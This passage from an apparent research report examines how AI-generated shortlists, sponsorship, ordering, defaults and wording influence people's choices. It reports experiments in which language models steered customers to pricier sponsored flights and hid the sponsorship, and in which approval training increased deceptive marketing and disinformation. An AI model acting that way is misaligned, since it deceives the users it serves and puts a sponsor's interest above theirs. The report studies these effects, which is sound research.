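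The results vary a good deal. Llama's sales pitches, after the simpler training, won about 56% of comparisons with those of the untrained model. Qwen's barely improved. Misconduct rose in 18 of 20 comparisons between a trained model and its untrained version, which looks like strong support for Armstrong, but some of the increases are tiny. The abstract reports a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, for example. This is a rise from 2.28% of Llama's pitches to 2.60%, or from about 23 to about 27 of the 1,024 test products, which could easily be chance. (The abstract pairs it with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain comes from the other training method.)

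Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is a clearer case, rising from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. In the same task, Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Selecting for approval can evidently make a model less truthful, but it doesn't always. The approval itself was genuine in a test with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. However, the models wrote about one product at a time, so the experiment shows how approval affects descriptions but not how it would affect the choice of products for a list.

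### When somebody pays for a place

A sponsor can change the criterion directly by paying the company that runs the model. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants. The operator's instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour certain airlines. A customer then asked for a recommendation, and the model had two flights to choose from, with the sponsored flight costing nearly twice as much as the other. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok-4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. All three have since been superseded, so the rates provide little evidence about current products, but they show how much models can differ under the same instruction.

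When details in the request suggested that the customer was well off, the models also recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time on average, compared with 48.6% for customers who seemed poor. The customers hadn't said that they were happy to pay more, so the models were acting on an assumption, though one could defend the difference because the extra cost matters less to a rich person.

In a follow-up experiment, Wu and colleagues tried to estimate how much weight each model gave to the two sides. They told the models the customer's wealth $w$ and the commission rate $p$, and fitted the probability of recommending the sponsored flight to

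$$P = \sigma\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, p\, c_s\right).$$

$c_s$ and $c_n$ are the prices of the sponsored and the other flight, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A high $\alpha$ means that the model tends to recommend the sponsored flight whatever the amounts, while $\beta$ and $\gamma$ measure the weight it gives to the customer's money and the company's. Most models had a moderate to high $\alpha$ and responded to the customer's money, but they responded less consistently to the commission. They may have been following the instruction to favour the sponsor without weighing what the company would earn. However, some models recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could have raised the rate only slightly.

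Customers can't easily see any of this. In another experiment, the customer asked to book a flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. When models brought up a sponsored alternative, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found that real shoppers seldom notice. Their 2,012 participants each chose an e-book from a catalogue in which the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. In an ordinary search with the sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. In a chat that placed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, not a significant difference. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of the people in that group reported noticing any bias.

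Because the sponsorship was random, its correlation with what a reader would enjoy was zero by design. The two-score model predicts that a shopper in this position loses the benefit of a search on her behalf but does no worse than chance. The results are consistent with that prediction. People could swap their book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no significant differences between groups. After the researchers told them which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. Real sponsors aren't random, though. Those with the largest margins can afford to pay the most, and a large margin often means a high price.

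The companies that run chatbots now have a strong incentive to sell such influence. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026) reports over 100,000 advertisers so far and 89 countries. OpenAI has promised to mark ads clearly and to keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers, according to Monitorul de Galati's *ChatGPT introduce reclame în 44 de țări*. But a language model does help place the ads. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) describes how the model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation and the system auctions the sponsored slots.

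If OpenAI keeps its promise, sponsors affect what appears beside the answer but not the answer itself. The flight and book experiments tested models that were instructed to sell while giving advice, so they aren't evidence that ChatGPT's answers favour advertisers. According to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*, OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with some US advertisers in September, and the experiments may be more relevant to those agents.

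Users may be able to defend themselves with a short prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. Adding a user prompt of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) removed the effect of sponsorship in every model. If the prompt asks the model to put the options in a table, as the title suggests, the user can compare prices herself. The defence doesn't apply to harmful sponsored products.

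Instructions from the operator were less reliable. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often but did not stop entirely. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time.

### Testing the criterion from outside

A user who can't see a model's instructions can still compare its recommendations, and Kops and Tsakas work out what she could learn from them. In their theory, the user presents a menu $S$, the AI interprets it as a possibly different menu $I(S)$, and it recommends the option it ranks highest in $I(S)$. She sees neither the interpretation nor the ranking. The theory assumes only that adding options to a menu never removes options from its interpretation.

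Suppose she asks for the best hotel on Station Street and the AI recommends the Bristol. She then asks for the best hotel in the district, which includes Station Street, and it recommends the Grand. The AI must have considered the Bristol for the first request, so by the assumption it also considered it for the second. It chose the Grand instead, so it ranks the Grand higher. This holds even if the Grand is also on Station Street, in which case the AI must have overlooked it the first time. If she now asks about the whole city and gets the Bristol again, no fixed ranking can explain the answers. Kops and Tsakas prove that a ranking and an interpretation of this kind can account for the AI's recommendations exactly when comparisons like these never form a cycle.

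Passing the test doesn't reveal the whole ranking, because several rankings can fit the same recommendations. An AI might agree with the user every time she checks and still disagree with her about options the checks never compared. A stricter condition makes the whole ranking identifiable. Under it, the AI may mistake one option for another, but only in a consistent, one-to-one way. With 20 hotels, 20 questions about single hotels would then reveal the mistakes, and 190 questions about pairs would reveal the ranking. Checking that the condition holds is much harder, because 20 hotels form over a million possible menus.

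The theory also assumes that the AI always gives the same answer to the same menu. Language models often don't, and Kops and Tsakas leave random answers to future work. Even a consistent ranking doesn't show the reason for it. An AI that ranks the Grand first because the hotel is excellent gives the same answers as one that ranks it first because the hotel paid. Wu and colleagues could separate these explanations only because they controlled the instructions and chose the sponsors at random, which an ordinary user can't do.

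The hardest case is a hotel that the AI never recommends. The AI may have considered the hotel every time and ranked it low, or it may never have considered it. In the theory, the user can find out which by offering a menu with only that hotel on it. If the AI recommends the hotel, then it also considered it on every larger menu and preferred something else. But this assumes that an AI that considers a hotel on a small menu also considers it on larger ones, which is least believable for a language model in this case. Typing the hotel's name adds it to the model's input, and the model might never have generated that name when the user just asked for somewhere to stay.

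## Which options are listed and which are left out

Leaving a hotel off an AI's list makes no difference to a traveller who wouldn't have booked it anyway. To measure how much a list's contents affect choices, researchers have to change the contents, leave people free to choose, and see whether they choose differently. They have done this on a large scale with cafeteria menus.

### Swapping dishes on a menu

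In *Impact of increasing vegetarian availability on meal selection and sales in cafeterias* (2019), Garnett, Balmford and colleagues analysed 94,644 hot meals sold in 2017 by three college cafeterias at the University of Cambridge. Two of the cafeterias varied their menus as usual, and the researchers tracked the changes. The third alternated each fortnight between one and two vegetarian options at lunch as an experiment. The researchers used the sales data to estimate the effect of increasing vegetarian dishes from a quarter of the options to half.

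| College | Vegetarian share of sales, a quarter of options vegetarian | Vegetarian share of sales, half of options vegetarian | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (observed) | 24.1% | 39.0% | 61.8% |
| B (observed) | 18.4% | 32.9% | 78.8% |
| C (experiment) | 19.1% | 26.9% | 40.8% |

The experiment found the smallest increase but gives the best evidence about cause. Outside the experiment, caterers may offer more vegetarian dishes when they expect people to want them, which would make the menu's effect on choices look larger than it is.

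In the experiment, doubling the vegetarian share of the menu raised vegetarian sales by 7.8 percentage points. Sales would not have changed if every diner had a fixed preference for meat or for vegetarian food, and would have risen by 25 points if diners had picked at random. The actual rise was about a third of the way from the first case to the second, and in the other two colleges it was nearly 60% of the way. On its own, the menu change explained only 3.9% of the variation between lunches in the experimental college. The day of the week, the week of term and the price difference between meat and vegetarian dishes explained more.

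The change didn't drive many customers away. Total sales stayed the same in two colleges and fell in College B from 138 to 128 meals per sitting. In the experimental college, people who had more vegetarian options at lunch didn't make up for it by eating more meat at dinner.

Becker, Garnett and colleagues repeated the test in six English workplaces, including car factories (*The effect of increasing availability of vegetarian meals on their sales*, 2026). Each cafeteria replaced one meat or fish dish at lunch with a vegetarian dish, starting in a randomly assigned week. Over 26,170 meals, the odds that a customer bought a vegetarian meal rose by 41%, which would take a cafeteria from 25% vegetarian sales to about 32%. Similar cafeterias that made no change showed no such rise. The kitchens failed to make the swap on about one day in five. Excluding those days, the odds rose by 63%.

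A diner whose preferences never change can still choose differently when the menu changes, so a different choice doesn't necessarily mean her preferences are weak. Suppose she likes mushroom risotto best, then beef stew, then bean chilli. If the menu has stew, chicken, fish and chilli, she takes the stew. If risotto replaces the fish, she takes the risotto. Becker and colleagues list this as one of several possible explanations. The others are that more vegetarian dishes make vegetarian food seem normal, that one of them is more likely to be in a prominent spot, and that they may be cheaper. Neither study can distinguish between these explanations.

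The menu experiments are good evidence for part of the claim about influence, since changing the list changed what people ate. They don't support the claim about goals, because the woman with the risotto got a lunch she preferred, even if the kitchen added it to reduce emissions.

### Leaving out the likely winner

The cafeterias didn't choose which dishes to leave off the menu by what people would have picked. Leaving out an option because the chooser would have picked it hurts the chooser much more than leaving one out at random, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the roster program has drawn six rosters at random and drops one before the ward manager sees them. On average, the best of $k$ random draws is $k/(k+1)$ of the way up her ranking, and the second best is $(k-1)/(k+1)$ of the way up.

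- If the program drops nothing, she gets the best of six, at the 86th percentile.
- If it drops one at random, she gets the best of five, at the 83rd.
- If it drops the one she would have picked, she gets the second best of six, at the 71st.

In each of the last two cases, the program removes one roster and leaves her with a list of five, but she loses about six times as much when the omission is deliberate.

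In some countries, a small body decides who may stand for election. Iran held an early presidential election in 2024 after President Ebrahim Raisi died in a helicopter crash. *Candidates*, a guide from the United States Institute of Peace, reports that 80 people registered and that the Guardian Council, an unelected body of six clerics and six scholars, approved six of them. Five were conservatives and one, Masoud Pezeshkian, was a reformist. The council rejected all four women who had applied. DW's *Iran* (2024) reported that it also barred former president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad again.

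The council did 3.7 bits of the selecting and the voters did 2.6, a fairly even split. Most of the listed candidates were conservatives, but the voters chose the only reformist, Pezeshkian. Two of the conservatives withdrew before the vote. Pezeshkian led the first round with 44%, then beat the hardliner Saeed Jalili in the run-off by about 2.8 million votes. So filling most of a list with one kind of candidate doesn't guarantee that one of them will win. Conservative voters had several candidates to divide their votes between in the first round, though the run-off would have corrected for that.

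The council still had considerable influence on the result. If it had also rejected Pezeshkian, someone else would have become president, though rejecting one of the conservatives who withdrew might have changed nothing. The election also can't show how any of the 74 rejected candidates would have done, because voters could choose only from the candidates the council had approved.

The dispute over Hong Kong's elections was also about the power to decide who is on the ballot. In August 2014 the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress decided that all of Hong Kong's voters could elect the city's leader starting in 2017, but only from two or three candidates, each backed by more than half of a nominating committee. The nominating committee would be modelled on the existing Election Committee, whose 1,200 members mostly sided with Beijing. In 2012 a candidate had needed nominations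 from only an eighth of the Election Committee, and a democrat, Albert Ho, had been able to stand.

Ordinary voters stood to gain by the elimination count, because most of them had no vote for the leader and would now have had a choice among three candidates, worth up to 1.6 bits each. Supporters of the proposal argued similarly that a vote between three people was better than no vote. Opponents thought it would give a popular mandate to whomever the committee had already accepted. They occupied major streets for weeks in 2014, and the city's legislature voted the plan down the next year. Voters therefore never chose from such a list, so the case shows only that many people cared more about who could get onto the list than about having a vote on it.

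### Making the list longer

A longer list is the obvious remedy when a list leaves people out. *The Longer Short List Effect*, an account in Scientific American by the lead researcher, describes experiments on informal hiring in which people wrote the list from memory. The researchers asked 858 people to name three actors for the lead in an action film, and then three more. Adding the second three raised the ratio of women to men from about 1:8 to about 1:6. When people with a background in technology proposed chief executives for a start-up, lengthening the list raised the ratio from about 1:6 to about 1:4.

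The researchers' explanation is that the first names to come to mind are the most typical ones, and that people have to move away from the type as they continue. They tested this by asking parents for role models. Parents of boys named mostly men at first and added more women when they extended the list. Parents of girls named mostly women at first, and the number of women fell by 7% in the extended list. So a longer list favours people who are unlike the first few named, rather than women in particular.

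In the last experiment, 2,166 people with experience in technology wrote a list of either three or six candidates and then chose one. The longer lists had 16% more women, relative to men. People chose a woman 17% of the time from the longer lists and 15% of the time from the shorter ones, which wasn't a significant difference. (A summary by Reynolds (2021), in *Longer interview shortlists could help women advance in male-dominated industries*, says that longer lists also led people to select more women, but the lead researcher's own account is the better guide.)

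The study was too small to show whether the list matters. If the rate at which women were chosen had risen exactly in line with their presence on the list, it would have gone from 15% to about 17.4%, which is almost what happened. With two groups of equal size, the margin of error on the difference is about three percentage points either way, so the result is consistent both with no effect and with an effect as large as the change in the list.

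The effect may also be smaller here than with a machine's shortlist, because these people wrote the lists they chose from. Someone with a favourite had probably named it among the first three, so three further names had little chance of winning. A manager who reads a program's list hasn't already put her favourite on it.

### When a language model writes the list

A shop can display only what it stocks, and the roster program selects from rosters that satisfy the ward's rules. A language model asked for a good drill produces names without a stock or catalogue to select from. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, call such models "emergent choice architects". *Choice architecture* is the way options are selected, ordered, described and preset before someone chooses. It is emergent here because nobody at the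 company decided which brands would appear.

One study tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on cordless drills, hiking jackets, coffee makers, cat food and boat cruises. The prompt gave only the product category and asked for up to five brands. Each model answered 40 times per category, each time in a new session without web search, for a total of 1,200 lists.

Several well-known brands never appeared on any list. Craftsman and Black+Decker were missing from the drills, L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer from the jackets, and Braun and Philips from the coffee makers. DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi were on every list of drills. Since a list had room for only five brands, all 240 lists must have named the same five, with only the order varying.

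A shopper who distrusts one chatbot and tries another will see the same drills, just as the hospital gained nothing by switching between products that returned the same five rosters. She would see Craftsman drills, which the chatbots left out, at a hardware shop that stocks them.

Popularity doesn't explain the omissions well. Malthouse and colleagues scored each brand as one divided by its position on a list, or zero if it was absent, and averaged these scores, so a brand that always came first would score 1. They compared the averages with a commercial measure of how readily consumers think of a brand. Disney Cruise Line rates far higher than Viking on that measure (111 against 70), but Viking was prominent in the lists and Disney scored only 0.015. For drills and jackets, the models favoured expensive brands. Across 82 brands, how often people searched for a brand on Google was the best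 predictor of its score. Searches may reflect what the models picked up in training, or both may reflect what interests people, and the data don't show which.

The researchers then checked whether a more detailed request would get the omitted brands listed. For two of these brands, they wrote 20 requests per category as plausible customers might, such as a teacher who takes students on field trips and wants a tough, affordable jacket in normal sizes. Finally, they wrote requests using language from the brands' own marketing.

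| Request | Lists with Craftsman | Lists with L.L.Bean |
|---|---|---|
| Product category only | 0% | 0% |
| A realistic customer's needs | 35.4% | 5.4% |
| The brand's own marketing language | 81.3% | 88.5% |

So the models had information about both brands and still left them out. A customer could reliably get L.L.Bean onto the list only by describing it in terms she would be unlikely to use unless she had already read its advertising. Malthouse and colleagues chose these two brands because they were missing from the lists, so the figures don't show how easily a customer could get other omitted brands listed. The tests also provide little evidence about chatbots that search the web before answering.

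### When the right product is on the list and still loses

All of this concerns which options get onto the list. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) also measured the final choice, and their results are evidence against the idea that candidate generation always matters more.

The researchers collected requests for advice posted on Reddit and the products that other users named in reply. A language model, Llama-70B, read each request without the replies and produced three lists of 20 products, which the researchers merged and cut to 40. They measured *coverage*, the share of requests for which the 40 included at least one product from the replies. The same model then chose from its own list three times, and the researchers measured how often it picked a product from the replies when the list included at least one.

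Coverage was 95.5% for laptops, 76.6% for cars and 57.1% for headphones. The model chose a product from the replies in 47.0% of covered requests for laptops, 26.5% for cars and 39.3% for headphones. Multiplying the two percentages for each product gives the rate across all requests.

| Product | Nothing from the replies on the list | On the list but not chosen | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops | 4.5% | 50.6% | 44.9% |
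| Cars | 23.4% | 56.3% | 20.3% |
| Headphones | 42.9% | 34.7% | 22.4% |

For laptops, eleven times as many requests failed at the final choice as at the list, and for cars, more than twice as many. For headphones, more requests failed at the list, but a covered request was still more likely to fail at the choice than a request was to fail at the list. The newer GPT-5.4 wasn't much better at choosing from its own lists, with 30.9% for cars and 24.0% for headphones.

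The length of the list partly explains this. Someone who picks one option from 40 contributes 5.3 bits, more than twice what the ward manager contributes by picking from five. The replies to all the car requests in the wider collection named 1,681 different products, so cutting those to 40 takes 5.4 bits, almost the same as the final pick. For laptops, with 737 names, the cut takes only 4.2 bits. (These counts are rough, since a car can go by several names.) Shorter lists shift the losses back to the first stage. With ten products instead of 40, coverage dropped to 85.8% for laptops, 59.6% for cars and 49.0% for headphones, and it would presumably be even lower with five. But the number of bits doesn't predict where a product gets lost, since headphones had the fewest names of the three (481) and the worst coverage.

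A bigger problem is that a product from the replies isn't necessarily a good one. The typical car request had only five replies, and the collected names include products that people mentioned as a comparison or advised against, so a model that leaves them out may be choosing well. Hallak and colleagues tried to check this by showing six models their own car recommendation alongside a product from the replies, without saying which was which. The models preferred the product from the replies, regardless of order, in only 1.9% to 6.5% of cases. This is some evidence that the models hadn't simply overlooked something better, but the judgments came from the same models that made the recommendations.

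They also ran a test that didn't depend on Reddit. Each list had four products from a shopping search, one labelled as an exact match for the query and three as irrelevant. Claude picked the match 73.6% of the time, GPT-5 70.2% and Llama-70B 67.4%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Shortened product titles and wrong labels may account for some of the misses, but putting a good option on a short list still doesn't guarantee that a model will choose it.

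In these experiments a model both generated the candidates and made the final choice, so nobody who posted a request chose from the 40 products. A person might do better than the model because she knows things about her needs that she didn't type, or worse because she would have to read about all 40. The results show that the second stage can lose a great deal, but not how much a human chooser would lose there.

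### Why omissions are hard to notice

When a list includes a bad option, the reader can check it. If a family needs six seats and the AI recommends a car with five, they can find the mistake by looking at the specifications. Hallak and colleagues checked 3,129 car recommendations against requirements such as four-wheel drive or a manual gearbox, and confirmed 34 violations and 356 cases that met the requirement. They couldn't settle most of the others, usually because the exact model or its specifications were unclear, but each check needed information about only one car.

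Checking for an omission requires information about cars that aren't on the list. Hallak and colleagues built an automatic warning for lists with inadequate coverage, but in practice it counted the candidates, so a list of the required length would have passed even if it left out every suitable car. The warning flagged 42 of 100 answers from one small model for listing too few cars.

Each study that found omissions had a second list for comparison. Malthouse and colleagues gathered competing brands from market data and added some from trial runs before they measured anything. If they had taken the brands only from the models' answers, the study would not have included Craftsman. In Iran, the candidates had registered openly, so newspapers could print the names of those the council rejected, but not its reasons, which it doesn't publish. There is usually no record of the options an advisory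 AI left out.

People can learn from experience that a listed option was bad, but they may never learn that a good one was left out. If the ward manager picks a roster that exhausts the night staff, she will hear about it within weeks. But nobody will complain that the program left out a roster that would have given everyone an extra free weekend. Similarly, nobody told the cafeteria customers that a vegetarian dish had replaced a meat dish, and the trial detected no drop in the cafeterias' takings.

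### When the list matters little

A hidden omission may still do the chooser no harm, most likely when the omitted options resemble the listed ones. A person who wants to put up some shelves and buys a Ryobi drill because no chatbot mentioned Craftsman has probably lost very little, though Craftsman may have lost a sale. The chooser needs a list that covers the differences she cares about. Five drills that differ only in brand are enough for someone who just needs a drill, but not for someone on a tight budget if all five are expensive.

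The same reasoning applies to a chooser with a firm preference that a single entry can satisfy. In the Cambridge experiment, the diners who already bought the most vegetarian meals didn't buy more when the kitchen offered a second vegetarian dish, apparently because one was enough. Diners who had bought the fewest responded most strongly. Presumably they chose a vegetarian lunch only when a dish appealed to them, and a second dish made that more likely.

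The list also matters less to someone who already knows the field. A carpenter who has used Craftsman drills for years will notice if an AI's list omits the brand, and can add it himself. A ward manager who has written rosters by hand for a decade may recognise that all five rosters on the screen share a fault that a sixth could avoid. But people mostly ask for a shortlist when they don't know the field, so those who rely on the list most are usually the least able to tell what is missing.

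## Order, defaults and wording within the list

A list can steer a chooser even if it contains everything she might want. The generator usually determines which option comes first, whether one is already ticked, and how each is described. So far this report has attributed to the ward manager all 2.3 bits of picking one roster from five. If the layout of the screen predicts her pick, some of those bits should be attributed to the layout instead.

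### What a popular top line costs the manager

Suppose 70% of ward managers take whichever of the five rosters the program lists first, and the other 30% divide evenly among the remaining four lines, 7.5% to each. The uncertainty (entropy) about which line a manager will choose is then

$$H = -0.7\log_2 0.7 - 4 \times 0.075\log_2 0.075 = 0.36 + 1.12 = 1.48 \text{ bits}.$$

The entropy of the manager's pick is 1.48 bits, compared with 2.32 bits if all five lines were equally popular. Position therefore accounts for 0.84 bits, or 36% of the 2.32, which leaves at most 64% for the manager's own judgment.

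How much of the 64% she uses depends on why the top line is popular, because different causes can produce the same 70%. Suppose, as before, that the five rosters are random draws from the million.

| Why 70% take the top line | Average pick in the manager's own ranking |
|---|---|
| The program predicts each manager's favourite, puts it first and is right 70% of the time | 83rd percentile |
| The order is random, and managers leave the top line only for something much better | 71st percentile |
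| The order is random, and 62.5% of managers never read past the top line | 63rd percentile |

Managers lose nothing when the program has learned what they like, since they all still end up with their favourites. In the table, "much better" means better by at least 51 percentile points, the margin that produces a 70% share. When most managers stop at the top line, 62.5% choose it without reading further. The other 37.5% read everything and take their favourite, which is on top a fifth of the time. This adds 7.5%, bringing the top line's share to 70%.

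The 64% figure is only a ceiling because some managers stop at the top line. A manager's favourite is below the top line four times out of five. When it is, there is a 37.5% chance that she picks it and a 62.5% chance that she takes the top line without reading further. That split carries 0.95 bits of uncertainty about her reading habits, which is unrelated to which roster she would like. Subtracting 0.8 × 0.95 from 1.48 leaves 0.72 bits that depend on her favourite, or 31% of the original 2.32 bits.

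Whether the bits the manager loses go to the program depends on how it orders the list. If it shuffles the list, they go to chance. If it always puts the cheapest of the five rosters first, every manager who stops reading there gets the cheapest roster, so the program's criterion affects the final choice as well as the shortlist.

### Search results in the wrong order

People may favour the top of a list because the best options are there, so researchers have to move the options to test whether position itself matters. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, had Cornell students answer questions with Google while a device tracked their eyes. The researchers swapped the top two results for one group and reversed the order of the whole page for another. None of the students suspected anything. Independent judges rated how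 promising each result looked.

Adding up the students who saw the normal page and those who saw the swapped one gives these counts of searches in which a student clicked only one of the top two results:

| The judges' opinion | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
| First result better | 34 | 2 |
| Equally good | 20 | 4 |
| Second result better | 15 | 9 |

Quality clearly mattered, but when the judges saw no difference, students still clicked the first result over the second by five to one, and they favored it even when the second was better. These ratios are rough because each group had only a handful of students. Eye tracking in the first phase of the study showed that students looked at the top two results almost equally often, so they didn't choose the first merely because they hadn't seen the second. Joachims and colleagues attribute the first result's advantage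 to trust in Google.

*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007), by the same team, used the three conditions again and reports a strong bias towards higher-ranked links, even when their descriptions were less relevant. Students who got the worse orderings examined the page more closely, but this did not offset the effect of the ordering.

Two other groups reversed the order of search results and got quite different answers. Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (*Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, 2008) tested 30 science students in Dublin on a copy of Google. The best result got 70% of first clicks when it was at the top of the page and 10% at the bottom. The result that Google had ranked tenth got 41% at the top and 2% in its usual place. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*) repeated the Cornell design with 25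 students in Germany in 2016. The best result got about 80% of first clicks at the top and about 50% at the bottom.

Reversing the page reduced clicks on the best result by six sevenths in Dublin but by only three eighths in Germany. The German students were mostly training in library and information work, which may have made them unusually careful. Schultheiß and colleagues conclude that position had more effect than relevance on where people looked, but relevance had more effect on what they clicked. Their measure of relevance may make the students seem better at choosing relevant results than they were, because the students rated the results themselves after each search and could have given higher ratings to whatever they had just chosen.

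### Does order change what people like, or only what they read?

In a dissertation, Ursu analysed 166,036 Expedia searches from 2012 and 2013, about a third of which listed hotels in random order. Customers clicked on hotels in the top five places about six percentage points more often than on comparable hotels below twentieth place, and on hotels in places six to ten nearly three points more often. But after a customer had clicked on a hotel, its place on the page made no difference to whether she booked it.

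The comparison with Expedia's own ranking shows why the shuffling was necessary. In that ranking, hotels near the top also sold better after a click, because Expedia had put the better hotels there. An analyst without the random data would have attributed some of the effect of hotel quality to position. *The Power of Rankings* (2018), the article that grew out of the dissertation, estimates the average effect of a position at \$1.92, less than earlier studies without random ordering had found.

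Expedia released only searches with at least one click, and it overrepresented searches that ended in a booking. Also, someone who scrolls to the twentieth hotel may click on it only if it looks especially good, which would raise the booking rate for hotels low in the list and could hide a real effect of position on bookings. Still, the simplest reading is that order mostly affects which hotels people open.

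If that is all order does, it works as a further round of elimination. The average page in the Expedia data had 27 hotels, and many customers in effect chose from a shorter list near the top. Order would not affect a manager who read all five rosters, so the manager in the worked case could recover the 0.84 bits by spending a few minutes reading them all.

The Cornell students are a problem for this explanation, since they looked at both top results and preferred the first anyway. Glick, Richards and colleagues (2014), in *How Does Ranking Affect User Choice in Online Search?*, also find that rank works partly by directing attention, but mainly because people let a search engine's reputation stand in for the reputation of the individual sites. (Microsoft, Google's rival in search, supported the work financially.)

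The two findings may be compatible. A hotel's page has photographs, a price and reviews, so customers who open it can judge the hotel without relying on the ranking. The short description under a search result contains much less information, so it makes sense for them to consult the ranking too. A manager who can read rosters shift by shift is like a customer looking at the hotel pages. But if she knows five ten-year plans only from the AI's summaries, she is like a customer looking at the search results, and the order would still influence her choice even if she read all five summaries.

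### Menus and elections

A menu is a better model for a list of five because diners can see all of it at once. Dayan and Bar-Hillel (2011), in *Nudge to nobesity II*, gave 240 students one of four versions of a pizzeria menu that differed only in the order of dishes within each category. They then had a Tel Aviv café alternate two versions of its menu over 30 days and recorded 951 orders. In both studies, about 55% of a dish's orders came when it was at either end of its category and 45% when it was in the middle. The abstract's "up to twice as popular" applies only to the dishes most affected by position.

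Items at the top of the category did no better than those at the bottom. Other researchers have found that people choosing among identical items tend to take one from the middle, and that candidates in one study of real ballots did best when listed first. Dayan and Bar-Hillel admit that they can't explain why menus show a different pattern. A designer who wants to favour one roster therefore can't assume that it should go on the top line.

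On a list of five equally attractive rosters, the menu effect would lower the entropy of the pick by about 0.007 bits, compared with 0.84 in the worked case. Entropy measures how unpredictable the pick is, so any one person's pick would be almost as hard to predict as before. Over many picks, the effect can still matter: a dish that moves from the middle of the menu to the end gains about a fifth in sales, which can be profitable for a restaurant that sells a thousand desserts a month.

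Much larger effects appear when the entries on a list are arguments. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson gave undecided voters a mock search engine that ranked pages favouring one candidate at the top. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the test within a set of experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Voting preferences shifted by 39.0%, compared with 37.1% in the earlier experiment. Both figures are relative to the candidate's support before the search, so a candidate who began with half the group would end with about 70%.

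An alert about the bias reduced the shift to 22.1%, and a more detailed alert reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating between pages for one candidate and pages for the other eliminated it. The two experiments agree closely, which is reassuring, though Epstein and Robertson worked on both. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, which Epstein also co-wrote, later applied the design to subjects other than elections, with 1,137 Americans who had no strong opinions on them. An independent replication would add more support.

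Here too, the order of the results determined what people read. Voters who stopped after the first few pages were in effect working from a shortlist, although the rest of the results were only a click away. Someone who reads five pages in favour of one candidate and none in favour of the other has one-sided information, and even a careful reader would move some way towards the favoured candidate, so these results don't show that people prefer whatever is on top.

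### An option already ticked

A default is the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing. The roster program could tick one of the five in advance, so the manager only has to press "confirm". *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

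Columbia Business School's summary of the same work translates this into a difference of 27% when there are two options. Assuming that the strength of people's preferences follows a normal curve gives almost exactly that number. If people are evenly divided to begin with, an option gets about 63% of choices when it is ticked in advance and 37% when the other one is, so the tick would change the choice of roughly 27 people in 100.

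*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) points out that the meta-analysis had an $I^2$ of 98%, which means that nearly all the variation between the studies reflected real differences rather than sampling error. Many studies found no effect or a negative one, and the positive effects ranged from 0.1 to 0.8. So the average poorly predicts what a ticked roster would do in a particular hospital.

A default saves effort, but people may also take it as advice. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects where people could read them as recommendations, and a default set by an advisory AI is easy to read that way. If the AI labels one of the five rosters "recommended" and also preselects it, the manager has something close to a single proposal. That could serve her well if the AI has good information about her ward, but she is likely to do less choosing than a list of five suggests.

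### The same option in different words

In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration of a framing effect, a change in choice caused by a change in description. They asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes.

| Description | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose it | One chance in three that all 600 will be saved, otherwise nobody: 28% |
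| Deaths | 400 people will die: 22% chose it | One chance in three that nobody will die, otherwise all 600: 78% |

If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so both groups chose between the same two programmes. The difference in wording changed the certain programme's share by 50 percentage points and reversed the majority.

Readers who respond to the wording may be rational, because the descriptions are incomplete. "200 people will be saved" leaves the other 400 unmentioned, and a reader who takes it to mean "at least 200" has a good reason to prefer the programme. This doesn't help the manager much, because summaries always leave things out and she too has to guess what is missing. "Meets 17 of the 20 requests for weekends off" and "refuses three requests for weekends off" can describe the same roster. A program could use the first style for rosters it ranks highly and the second for the others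 without writing anything false.

Unlike Tversky and Kahneman's participants, who had only a written description, a ward manager can open the roster and count the weekends herself. As with order, wording should matter most when the option is too large or too technical for anyone to inspect directly.

### An option that nobody is meant to pick

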